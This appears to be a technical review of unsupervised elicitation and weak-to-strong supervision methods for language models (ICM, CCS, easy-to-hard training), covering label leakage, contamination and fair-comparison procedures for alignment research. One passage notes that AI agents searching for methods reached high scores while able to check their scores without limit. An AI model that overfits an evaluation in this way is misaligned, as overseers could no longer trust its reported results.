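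How often people agree with each other helps explain a low score. Two people who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 52% of pairs. If they agreed on 80%, they would share many of their mistakes, perhaps because both relied on the same stereotypes about how men and women write. Adding more votes would help if the errors were independent, but would do little if most of them were shared.

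The researchers also have to report how they combined the labels and handled ties. Better still, they can publish every annotator's answer to every item, so that readers can recompute the vote and compare the annotators with the model on the same items.

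## Comparing with weak models and with labels from easier tasks

Human annotators are slow to recruit, and an experimenter can't choose how often they will be wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore replaced them with a small language model. A small model can label thousands of examples quickly, experimenters can choose the size of the gap between supervisor and student, and the setup works for any task with gold labels. A weak model's mistakes also depend on the example, as a struggling person's do, which makes them harder to correct for than errors spread evenly at random.

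Wen and colleagues discard a poor supervisor's labels. This is sensible if the strong model's own guesses are better, but it could also lose useful information.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The table gives the share of the performance gap that the students recovered.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | With the best addition |
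|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 80%, with a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, with models of intermediate size passing labels up the chain |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Roughly 10–20 points more, after training on the text of the replies without the preference labels |

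With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is a larger improvement than the figures of one half and 80% suggest.

The confidence loss changes the label the student trains on. As Lang and colleagues write it, the new target mixes the weak label with the student's own answer:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

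Here f_w is the weak model's probability for "True", and f̂_t is 1 if the student's own probability is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α is usually 0.5. If the weak model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 and the student says "False", the target is 0.4, which still favours "False". At this α, a weak label can make the student less confident, but the target never favours the weak model's answer over the student's. Because the student learns partly from its own labels, the 80% is a result for a mixture of weak supervision and self-training, and comparing it with ICM doesn't compare pure weak supervision with no weak supervision.

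The confidence loss is also unreliable. Burns and colleagues found that with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. When Lang and colleagues had GPT-2 supervise Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, the loss lowered PGR from 0.04 to −0.11. With the better Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, it raised PGR from 0.18 to 0.33. A student that has learned little from a very poor supervisor may become more confident in its own mistakes. The research group EleutherAI tried several changes to weak-to-strong training and saw possible signs of consistent improvement only from a variant of this loss.

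### Where the analogy with human supervisors fails

Burns and colleagues describe two differences between their setup and people supervising a superhuman model. Both probably make today's results look too good.

Future models may imitate human errors more readily than strong models imitate the errors of weak ones. Models trained on human text are likely to become very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human labels could learn to predict what a person would say, mistakes included. Large models get no such pretraining on the mistakes of small models. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should reproduce the supervisor exactly and give a PGR of zero, so the gains depend on the student imitating its supervisor imperfectly.

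This affects weak-to-strong training more than label-free elicitation, which has no human labels to copy but could still settle on popular opinion if that is the most coherent answer. A label-free method that narrowly loses to weak labels today could win when the supervisors are human and the model predicts people well. Experimenters can test this by building weak labels whose errors are easy to imitate. In early experiments of this kind, Burns and colleagues found that student models generalised better when the errors were hard to imitate, and that the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. They also suggest using eight- or nine-year-old children as supervisors.

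The other difference is pretraining leakage, which means that the pretraining text contains human-level answers. Leakage also helps label-free methods. Burns and colleagues conjecture that it benefits prompting more than fine-tuning. On many tasks, prompting their largest models with five gold-labeled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on gold labels, which may be partly due to leakage.

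In another experiment, which doesn't have this problem, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise vision models pretrained on images without classification labels. These models did much better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong training can bring out abilities that the pretraining data never demonstrated directly. It is less clear that the same would hold for a language model judging complicated code.

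### Both kinds of method on one testbed

Published scores for ICM and for weak-to-strong training use different models, datasets and floors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned both kinds of method on the same pair of models. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Every task was binary classification, with one test set similar to the training data and one different from it.

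| Task | Training data and similar test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Solutions to DAPO-Math-17K problems | Solutions to AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems |
| Code | Solutions to easy to medium TACO problems | Solutions to medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

They tuned four methods by hand:

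- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the weak labels that the teacher was confident about;
- unsupervised elicitation, starting from the strong model's zero-shot predictions;
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge.

A fifth baseline was a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic optimised for its base models. After two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the other four methods, the best PGR on chat preference was 0.23. Most baselines on the testbed scored around 0.2. For code, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a later score of 0.47 as double the human-tuned result, so that result was also about 0.23.

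The individual scores for the five baselines appear only in a bar chart, without printed values. The top chat score of 0.23 probably came from training on weak labels, because two other charts mark the baseline with a grey square, described in one caption as the strongest human baseline and in the other as weak-to-strong generalisation from Burns and colleagues. Whichever method scored 0.23, unsupervised elicitation recovered no more than that on chat.

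That is far below the 0.9 and above that ICM and simple bootstrapping reached on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the gap, since Jiaxin Wen is the first author of both this work and the ICM paper. The testbed was harder, because half of the testing was on shifted data and the researchers had tried to remove patterns that would reveal the answers, for example by balancing correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty. The floor was also the weak teacher's score, and the strong model was smaller than those in the ICM experiments. The accuracies behind the PGRs would help to separate these explanations, but the post gives only the ratios.

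Weak supervision does no better, and the scores are too close together to establish a ranking. The scores also don't show that the strong model lacked the ability. AI agents that searched for methods on the same testbed later reached 0.97 on chat, although they could check their scores without limit.

A weak model can also supervise in ways that require less ability. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the weak model only has to suggest a revision that doesn't mislead the strong model, which uses the suggestion to improve its own answer. In critic training, by contrast, the strong model writes the critiques. A comparison that includes only weak labels could therefore underestimate weak supervision.

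### Training on easier tasks

Easy-to-hard training relies on the model applying the standard it learns from easy questions to the hard ones. Hase and colleagues measure how well this works with the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\mathrm{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are the same model's score on hard test questions. "Easy" is its score after training on easy examples, "Hard" is its score after training on correctly labelled hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is its zero-shot score. If those scores are 57%, 60% and 50%, the SGR is (57 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 0.7. The SGR is the PGR formula with the zero-shot score as the floor, so an experimenter can place a label-free method on the same scale by testing it on the same hard questions. Hase and colleagues chose this floor because their strong model often did much better without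 any labels than a weaker model did with supervision.

With Llama 2 70B, SGR was usually between 70% and 100% on four datasets covering school science, college science and maths, arithmetic word problems and general knowledge. On the two science datasets, prompts with ten easy examples worked as well as prompts with ten hard ones. SGR fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

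Easy labels can even be the better choice when hard ones are expensive or unreliable. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave higher accuracy when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

However, the ceilings were low because Hase and colleagues had only 603 college questions, and they trained probes and fine-tuned models on 160 examples to leave enough for testing. A larger set of hard labels would probably have raised the ceiling and lowered the SGR. Part of the gain may also have come from showing the model what kind of answer to give, as random-label prompts do. Hase and colleagues checked for this with trivially simple examples in the same format, and found that accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as their format. They didn't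 report results for random-label prompts on those datasets, which would be a stricter test.

### Why later results disagree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They measured difficulty by the answers of thousands of language models, using the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives every question i a difficulty β_i and every language model j an ability θ_j, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

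$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

One study sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Models transferred best to the neighbouring groups. When the training and test questions were far apart in difficulty, the trained model sometimes did worse than the same model with zero-shot prompting.

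The two studies mean different things by "easy". Kordi and colleagues found little relationship between difficulty for models and most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. If a set of questions that people find easy includes many that models find hard, training on it exposes the model to questions that vary widely in difficulty for models, which could explain why Hase and colleagues saw such good transfer. Human difficulty is the relevant kind here because it determines which examples people can label reliably.

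Other differences make it hard to treat the newer study as a refutation. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, which already follow instructions and so may have less to gain from examples. Each difficulty group had about 76 to 1,200 questions, and fine-tuning on a small group can do damage unrelated to difficulty. They also had no separate training set at the same difficulty as each test group, so their results show gains over zero-shot prompting but lack the ceiling needed to calculate SGR. Someone planning to use easy-to-hard training should measure the difficulty of the training and test questions in both ways, and vary the difficulty gap between the two sets.

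*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates the cost of moving to a new kind of data from the cost of weak labels. It tests reward models trained in one domain, S, on another domain, T. With A for accuracy on T, the shortfall from a model trained on T's gold labels is

$$\underbrace{A(\text{gold}_T)-A(\text{gold}_S)}_{\text{cost of transfer}}+\underbrace{A(\text{gold}_S)-A(\text{weak}_S)}_{\text{cost of weak labels}}$$

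For plain weak-to-strong training, the average shortfall was 6.37 points, of which weak labels accounted for only 1.15. The other 5.22 points came from transfer, and better weak-to-strong training can't remove them. The same calculation works with easy tasks as S and hard tasks as T. A label-free method can avoid the transfer loss by training directly on the hard inputs, so it could outperform training on easy tasks even if wrong labels lowered its score by a few points.

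### Combining self-generated labels with outside ones

Self-generated labels can be combined with outside ones. Lang and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, they train the strong model on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B on SciQ, this raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.65.

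The classifier needs gold labels from another dataset because its training examples must record whether the model's answers were right. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, SciQ accuracy was between 89.8% and 90.7%, depending on which dataset supplied the gold labels, compared with 88.1% for plain weak-to-strong training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on those gold labels.

Weak labels can also determine which side of a CCS probe means "true". One method on the Qwen testbed chooses the side that agrees with most of the weak labels, then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agree. After further training to make confident predictions that stay consistent when the two replies are swapped, it reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat.

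Another method on that testbed treats each weak label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher picks B for 40% of the pairs in which A is better and 60% of those in which B is better, the updated chance for A is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61$$

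The label lowers the model's confidence without reversing its answer. The method estimates the teacher's error rates for each kind of example, trains the student on the updated probabilities, and repeats the process with the student's new predictions. It reached 0.78 on chat. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

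Burns and colleagues suggest another way to combine the signals. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained on gold labels averaged 72% on the original strong model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, because the fine-tuning had made the right answer easier to read from the activations. Full fine-tuning on gold labels averaged 82%. An experimenter could replace the gold-trained probe with CCS to test whether an unsupervised method also benefits from fine-tuning on weak labels.

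Another approach is to start with easy tasks and have the model generate the labels. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small Gemma model trained without an answer key on logic puzzles about two or three people. After three rounds, its accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%. One round with correct answers raised it to 46.6%, so label-free training recovered 84% of that gain, though it took three rounds to do so. Adding a final round with correct answers raised accuracy to about 53%, and label-free training recovered only about 59% of the gain to that score.

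Combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training doesn't guarantee a robust method. In stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, these combinations sometimes beat other approaches, but no technique did well reliably, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

### How to run the comparison

A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the source of supervision.

1. Use the same checkpoint of the strong model for every method. Either fine-tune with all the labels or use them all in prompts, and measure every method from the same floor and ceiling.
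2. Give every method the same unlabelled hard inputs. Easy-to-hard training should be allowed to use them too, for instance by labelling them after it has learned from the easy examples. Training on the text alone can help, as it did for reward modelling, so offer that step to every method and to the ceiling.
3. Set the tuning budget in advance. Count the configurations, random seeds and working hours for each method, including prompt writing. Use the same rule to choose a configuration and a stopping point, without looking at gold labels for the hard task. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained about 15 points of PGR merely by using gold labels to decide when to stop training.
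4. Add the cheap alternatives: a good zero-shot prompt, a random-label prompt, and the weak supervisor itself. Report its accuracy beside the strong model's zero-shot accuracy. If the weak model scores lower, its labels help only where it catches mistakes that the strong model makes.
5. For a hybrid, also run each part alone with the same tuning budget. A method that combines self-generated and weak labels should beat both self-generated labels and weak labels, since otherwise the extra supervision has added nothing.
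6. Publish the accuracies on the same hard test items, along with a list of the outside information that each method received.

Such a list might look like this:

| Method | Labels for the hard inputs | Other information to declare |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | None | Task description, consistency rules and the grouping of related examples |
| Weak-to-strong training | Weak model's labels | Gold labels used to train the weak model |
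| Easy-to-hard training | None | Gold labels for easy examples, and the method used to rate difficulty |
| Selective training, from Lang and colleagues | Weak model's labels and the strong model's own | Gold labels used to train the weak model, and those from other datasets used to train the classifier |

The gold labels used to train a weak supervisor are easy to overlook. Lang and colleagues, following Burns and colleagues' protocol, take up to 20,000 examples per task and train the weak model on gold labels for half of them. The strong model is then trained with supervision from a model that used up to 10,000 gold labels for the same task, while ICM uses none. This is acceptable if the weak model stands in for a person whose skill came from elsewhere. If those gold labels would be available in practice, the comparison should also include a strong model trained directly on them.

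## Keeping test labels out of the method

Label leakage occurs when gold labels influence any choice made in developing a method that is said to use none. Scoring a finished classifier with gold labels isn't leakage, since every comparison needs that. In most documented cases, a researcher used the labels to settle something that looked minor, such as which side of a probe means "true", rather than training on them by mistake.

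### A probe's direction and layer

Burns, Ye and colleagues reported the better of a CCS probe's two possible accuracies. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but that bit can raise the reported accuracy a lot. A probe that is 85% accurate when read one way is 15% accurate when read the other way, so choosing between them at random would give 50% on average.

Even a probe that only guesses gains a little. On n balanced test items, the higher of its two accuracies is on average about

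$$0.5+\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 51.3% for Alpaca's 933 items. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they reported the best layer as well as the better direction. If ten layers all guessed independently, the best of them would score about 53%, and the published CCS score on Alpaca is 53.0%. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the calculation is rough, but there is little sign that CCS found anything on that task. Its 67.0% on GSM8K and 63.0% on TruthfulQA are too high for luck of this kind. Since CCS was the rival method, the leak worked against ICM, which still led by 10 to 28 points. The harm is to anyone who quotes these figures as what an unsupervised probe can do.

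Researchers can choose a layer without using labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues mostly used the last layer, and for models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. They also trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which needs no labels either. Canavan and colleagues chose their layer by CCS's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K. That is reasonable for their political statements and bash commands, which are unrelated to GSM8K, but harder to justify for their modified versions of GSM8K. It also favours CCS over the other probes they tested.

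Burns, Ye and colleagues describe a way to tell which side of the probe means "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false, and the side the probe puts it on is the "false" side. This works only if the model can judge joined statements, so an experimenter should use many pairs and go with the majority result.

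A simpler remedy is to label a few examples and report doing so. With five labelled examples, a majority vote picks the right direction 97% of the time for a probe that is 85% accurate, but only 73% of the time for one that is 63% accurate. A few labels are therefore enough for a good probe, but for a poor one, the published practice of taking whichever direction scores better hides a real risk of reversing every answer.

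Choosing prompts can leak labels in the same way. To test how little data CCS needs, Burns, Ye and colleagues trained it using only the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset. Identifying that prompt requires labels, so the finding that CCS can sometimes work with a single pair of statements slightly overstates what it can do without them. Their main experiments avoid this problem by averaging over about nine prompts per dataset.

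### When to stop

Choosing when to stop the search can also require gold labels. In the failed reproduction of ICM by Shrivastava and colleagues, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels peaked at about 75% and fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples in its batch. The accuracy of the gender labels fell from about 65% to about 60%.

By the end of the Alpaca run, accuracy had fallen almost 30 points from its peak to 46%, which is within sampling error of guessing (50%). A researcher who plotted accuracy during the run could have stopped at the peak and had a respectable set of labels. Shrivastava and colleagues decided that reporting the peak would be unfair, because the window of high accuracy was short and someone using an unsupervised method can't assume they have a good enough validation set to find it.

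It isn't clear why the runs failed, since the method worked for Alizadeh and colleagues on moral judgements. The cause could be the published code, the prompts, or an instability that affects only some datasets. Until the cause is known, ICM's published scores on Alpaca and gender deserve less confidence than its repeated runs suggest.

Some stopping rules need no test labels. The experimenter can fix the number of steps in advance, or stop once the search has labelled every example. A rule could also use ICM's own score, divided by the number of labels because the total tends to fall as the labelled set grows. Whether this rule would have helped here depends on how the score changed during the collapse. If the search moved to a labelling that was coherent but wrong, the score per label may have risen while accuracy fell, in which case the rule would have kept the bad labels. Plotting score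 per label and accuracy together on a dataset with known answers would show whether this happens.

The same issue comes up when choosing the number of passes through the data in fine-tuning, or when choosing one run out of several. A user can spot some failed runs without labels, such as a run that labels every example "True". They can't tell which of the remaining runs is the most accurate, so the result to report is either their average accuracy or the accuracy of the run that a label-free rule selects.

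### Grouping answers on TruthfulQA

Wen and colleagues state ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". Taken literally, this doesn't suit the dataset, because a question can have several correct answers in different words. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule ICM actually used was based on the gold labels. It required two answers to the same question to share a label if their gold labels matched and to get opposite labels if they didn't.

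The question about Europe's biggest non-capital city shows the effect of this. The answer key marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all "False". Suppose the model, judging each claim separately, gives "True" a probability of 5% for London, 5% for Rome, 20% for Moscow and 60% for Saint Petersburg (invented numbers). The table shows the most probable labelling under each of three rules.

| Rule | Labellings allowed | Most probable labelling | Correct labels |
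|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | Only Saint Petersburg "True" | 3 of 4 |
| At most one answer is true | 5 | Only Saint Petersburg "True" | 3 of 4 |
| Answers with the same gold label share a label | 2 | All four "False" | 4 of 4 |

The answer key corrects the mistake about Saint Petersburg, which logic alone doesn't do. The key leaves only "all True" and "all False", and the model's confidence about London and Rome makes "all False" almost a thousand times more likely. The model's judgement of one easy claim can therefore determine the labels of several harder ones.

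The grouping also helps a model that knows no geography. The four claims contradict one another, so labeling all of them "True" in a prompt may make the labels harder for the model to predict. ICM would then tend to choose "all False" for reasons unrelated to cities.

Grouping can also lower accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues copied the grouping for their own baselines to make the results comparable, and gave "True" to whichever group contained the highest-scoring answer. If Saint Petersburg had the highest score, this would mark all four cities "True" and get every one wrong. Grouping extends the model's most confident judgement to the other answers, so it raises accuracy when that judgement is usually right.

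The leak can't account for most of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, where it scored 90.9%, but it could easily account for ICM finishing within 1.1 points of gold labels. The finished classifier judges test answers one at a time, so the answer key can only have affected the score through the training labels. Wen and colleagues also ran ICM on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule and got only moderately worse results. A rerun with a clean rule is needed before claiming that ICM matches gold labels on TruthfulQA.

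A rule that keeps test labels out of the method uses only the text. GSM8K's rule already does this, because the text shows whether two solutions end in the same number. On TruthfulQA, a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing or contradict each other, without being asked which is true. It would make mistakes, and the method's score should reflect their effect.

### Comparing answers at test time

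Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when the classifier's test predictions must be consistent. They left those figures out of their main results because a user may have only one answer to check.

Comparing solutions in pairs can raise accuracy substantially. Suppose that truth scores for right and wrong solutions follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the scores of two solutions to the same problem are independent. A classifier that is 77% accurate on single solutions would then pick the right solution from a pair with one right and one wrong about 85% of the time. GSM8K's test set consists of such pairs, so comparing them could add eight points without any better elicitation.

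*The Neighbour's Label* (2026), a study of leakage in classifying the turns of a conversation, gives the general principle: "What counts as leakage depends on the claim". It allows a classifier to use the labels of earlier turns only if someone would have observed them by the time of the prediction. By that standard, a system that samples ten solutions and picks one may compare them, but a checker that receives one solution from a student may not compare it with others. Comparison also seems legitimate on Alpaca, although Shrivastava and colleagues exclude it there too. Anyone with two replies to rank can write both "A is better" and "B is better" and compare the scores. CCS similarly reads a "Yes" and a "No" version of each question. If a method compares claims at test time, the ceiling and the baselines should do so as well.

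*The Neighbour's Label* also found that showing classifiers the labelled previous turn helped when the conversation continued in the same way and hurt when it changed. The overall score could therefore rise, fall or stay flat, so an unchanged score does not prove that an evaluation is free of leaks.

### Knowing that the classes are balanced

Experimenters usually know that half of their examples are true, because they built the dataset that way. Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced their data and used this knowledge to improve the zero-shot baseline. They moved the cut-off between "True" and "False" until the model gave each answer half of the time, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS scored 71.2%. They deserve credit for making this adjustment, which reduced CCS's lead from 8.4 points to 4.

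The same adjustment could lower accuracy on a real task. If 90% of the examples are true and a method ranks them perfectly, forcing half of its answers to be "False" limits its accuracy to 60%.

A method can also assume balanced labels by using prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples. When the labels are random, the equal split hardly matters, since Shrivastava and colleagues got similar results when they drew each label independently. Selecting the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions requires a stronger assumption, because in a very unbalanced set many of the predictions selected for the rarer label would be wrong.

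The gender task has a less obvious version of the problem. Only someone who knew the bloggers' genders could have paired each man's post with a woman's. *Position* (2026), an essay about vision research, describes more generally how human supervision enters models called unsupervised through their data and learning objectives.

Canavan and colleagues don't let methods use the balance of true and false items in training. They score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC measures ranking well and needs no cut-off, but a user who has to accept or reject single answers still needs one. A report should therefore also give the accuracy at a cut-off chosen without knowledge of the balance. If the method assumes a 50/50 split, the report should state that and show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

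### What the ICM authors did to prevent leaks

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their results, which seemed too good and too close to those from training on real labels, so they reran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the algorithm on that. One coauthor replicated the findings independently, using the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model and a different codebase. They chose α, the weight on mutual predictability, based on search speed, not accuracy.

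These precautions are good, and better than most papers report. The label-free copy rules out the crudest error, in which the program reads the answers, but not necessarily the TruthfulQA problem. The datasets include identifiers that record which combinations of labels are possible. If someone derived those identifiers from the labels, removing the label column could still leave them in the file. A second codebase catches programming errors but would repeat any flaw in the data or design that both versions share.

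The α rule needs no gold labels for each new dataset, but the knowledge behind it probably came from using them. Wen and colleagues write that a large α usually gives better labels and that starting from eight random labels often works well, and it is hard to see how they learned this without checking accuracy somewhere. That is harmless if they learned it on datasets they didn't report, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

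A stricter test would have caught the grouping problem. The test is to replace every gold label in the source data with a random one, rebuild the method's input files from scratch, and run the method again with the same random seed. If the output changes by more than the small numerical differences that occur between any two runs, gold labels are reaching the method. The test covers only the code and the data, so it can't detect a researcher who looked at the scores and changed a setting.

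### Pretraining contamination

Labels can also reach the model before the experiment begins, if its pretraining text included the test questions and their answers. Handling the files more carefully can't fix this, so it needs separate treatment. It also tends to favour label-free methods, because a model that has memorized the answers can label the examples correctly by itself, whereas training on gold labels supplies the answers anyway.

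Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect the text that Meta used to train Llama, so they give four indirect arguments that contamination is not a serious worry.

1. The Llama base models have low zero-shot scores. This is weak evidence, because the low scores partly reflect an unclear prompt, and a model could know the answers without showing it.
2. They turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, which differ from the original format. That prevents the model from simply reciting a remembered text. But a model that remembers that the answer to a problem is 5 can still recognise a solution that ends in 5.
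3. Earlier work found that training with random rewards improves the benchmark scores of Qwen models, apparently because of leaked data, and that Llama models don't show this. The argument does favour Llama over Qwen. It only rules out one symptom, however, and contamination varies from one dataset to another.
4. The data for the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment was not in that model's pretraining corpus. This is the strongest of the four, because Anthropic could know it directly. It covers only that experiment.

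None of the arguments covers the gender task very well. Its blog posts come from a public corpus described in 2006, so Llama may have been trained on them, possibly alongside the bloggers' profiles.

Burns, Ye and colleagues knew that T0, one of their six models, had been trained on nine of their ten datasets, including some of the test items. Its zero-shot accuracy was 90.5% after the 50/50 adjustment, as good as a supervised probe, while CCS reached 77.6%. They left T0 out of their averages; including it would have reduced CCS's lead over zero-shot prompting from 4.0 points to 1.2. They were right to exclude it, and T0's results show that contamination can favour a baseline over the method under test.

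When the training corpus is secret, experimenters can use questions written after the model's training cutoff. They can also rewrite older questions, for instance by changing the numbers in a maths problem and recomputing the answer. If the label-free method loses much more accuracy on the rewritten questions than the gold-trained model does, its original accuracy probably came partly from memorized answers.

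### A procedure

1. List every choice that the method requires: prompt, layer, direction, cut-off, grouping rule, α, number of steps, number of passes through the data, and how to pick among runs. Beside each, write down how someone without labels would make it.
2. Fix all of them on other datasets, where using gold labels is fine. Don't use a modified version of a dataset that will appear in the final comparison. If the rule for a choice is "whatever works best", it isn't finished yet.
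3. Build the input files from the text alone, and give the gold labels to a separate scoring program, preferably one that somebody else runs. Then do the random-label test described above.
4. Log each look at the test score, including looks at failed runs, and note what changed afterwards. (Searching for a method by scoring many versions is a larger problem of the same kind.) Even a short note helps. A commenter on the blog post by Wen and colleagues, who tried ICM's idea on probes, wrote that he had taken the better of the two directions and that his settings were the first he had tried. A reader can then see that one of the choices used labels and that the others probably didn't.
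5. Run several seeds, and publish the accuracy of the labels over the whole of each run, with the stopping point marked. The headline score should be the one at that point, even if an earlier one was higher.

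## Testing tasks where the target concept is not the most salient

An experimenter can overrate a method even when it uses no gold labels. In the GSM8K data, the clearest difference between two solutions to the same problem is often that one is correct. A method that labels examples by their most salient difference will then score well, even if it would fail on data where a different property is most salient. Detecting this requires tasks with a rival feature, meaning a property other than the target concept that a method could use to label the examples consistently.

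### What salience means and how to measure it

Salience is how readily a model picks out a concept as the one that a set of examples is about. It depends on the prompt and the examples as well as the model. For example, answer length could be highly salient if the answers range from one line to a page, but not at all salient if they are all equally long.

Researchers rarely measure salience directly. More often, they see a method label examples by a feature other than truth, infer that this feature was more salient, and then cite its salience to explain the failure. That reasoning is circular and could explain any failure. Canavan and colleagues, for example, found that adding a professor's opinion to maths problems hurt performance more than changing the punctuation or the tense. They hypothesize that the opinion was more salient. Testing this would require ranking the three features by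 salience before running the methods.

The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 used one independent measure, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on gold labels. High accuracy means the concept is easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't show how the concept ranks against others. To compare two concepts, the experimenter has to train a second probe on the rival, and even then the two may tie. For example, the probes might read the correct answer and the professor's opinion with 95% accuracy each.

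Two other measures would be closer to how the methods work. For unsupervised probes, an experimenter could calculate how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for. For methods that use few-shot prompts, they could write ambiguous prompts in which the professor always endorses the correct response, then test the model on new items where the professor is wrong. If the model picks the response the professor endorses on 80% of these items, the professor's opinion is more salient than correctness in that prompt. Both measures could predict failures, but they need gold labels, so they work only on stand-in tasks.

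A low score can have different causes, and the table separates them.

| Situation | Example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target is the most salient concept | Ordinary GSM8K | Label-free methods score close to the ceiling |
| The model represents the target, but a rival is more salient | GSM8K with a professor's opinion added | A probe trained on gold labels does well, but label-free methods follow the rival |
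| The model can't know the target | A private preference, or facts missing from its training | Neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge settles the answers |

### The poem test

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for label-free methods. They imagined a person who prefers poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". That poem counts as the better one, but the prompt asks which poem is better without mentioning the sun. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing.

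The model has no way to identify the target in this test, although "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" describes the problem as a concept that is not salient. Llama can presumably recognise the word "sun", but nothing in its input indicates that the experimenter cares about it. One sentence in the prompt or a few gold labels would supply that information, so a high score from gold-trained prompting would not show that ICM should have succeeded.

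ICM's labels may have been coherent despite scoring at chance, because they could have been based on rhyme or length rather than anything to do with the sun. Scoring the labels against a few such features would test this.

The poem test is a useful check for label leakage, since a method without access to the labels can't reliably beat 50% on it. But it doesn't test what happens when the model represents the target concept and another concept is more salient. That case is more worrying for someone using elicitation, because the model's knowledge gives them good reason to expect success.

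### Consistency fits many features besides truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that we have no principled reason to expect CCS to find truth. They prove that any yes-no property of the questions can meet CCS's consistency and confidence requirements.

Let h be such a property, equal to 1 or 0 for each question. It could be whether the question has an odd number of letters. Now take a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. Its CCS loss is

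$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0$$

The left-hand term is 0 because the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term is 0 because one of the probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend only on the number of letters.

A second proof covers probes with less extreme outputs. Given any probe and any alternative labelling, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree. The new probe produces the alternative labelling with the same loss. (This holds for a symmetrised version of the loss, since the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

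The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that CCS would find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to count letters, and training may be more likely to reach some solutions than others. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and their case depends on experiments showing which features the probes find in practice.

The experiments mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and compared CCS with two methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters. The experiments used 50 random seeds to train each method.

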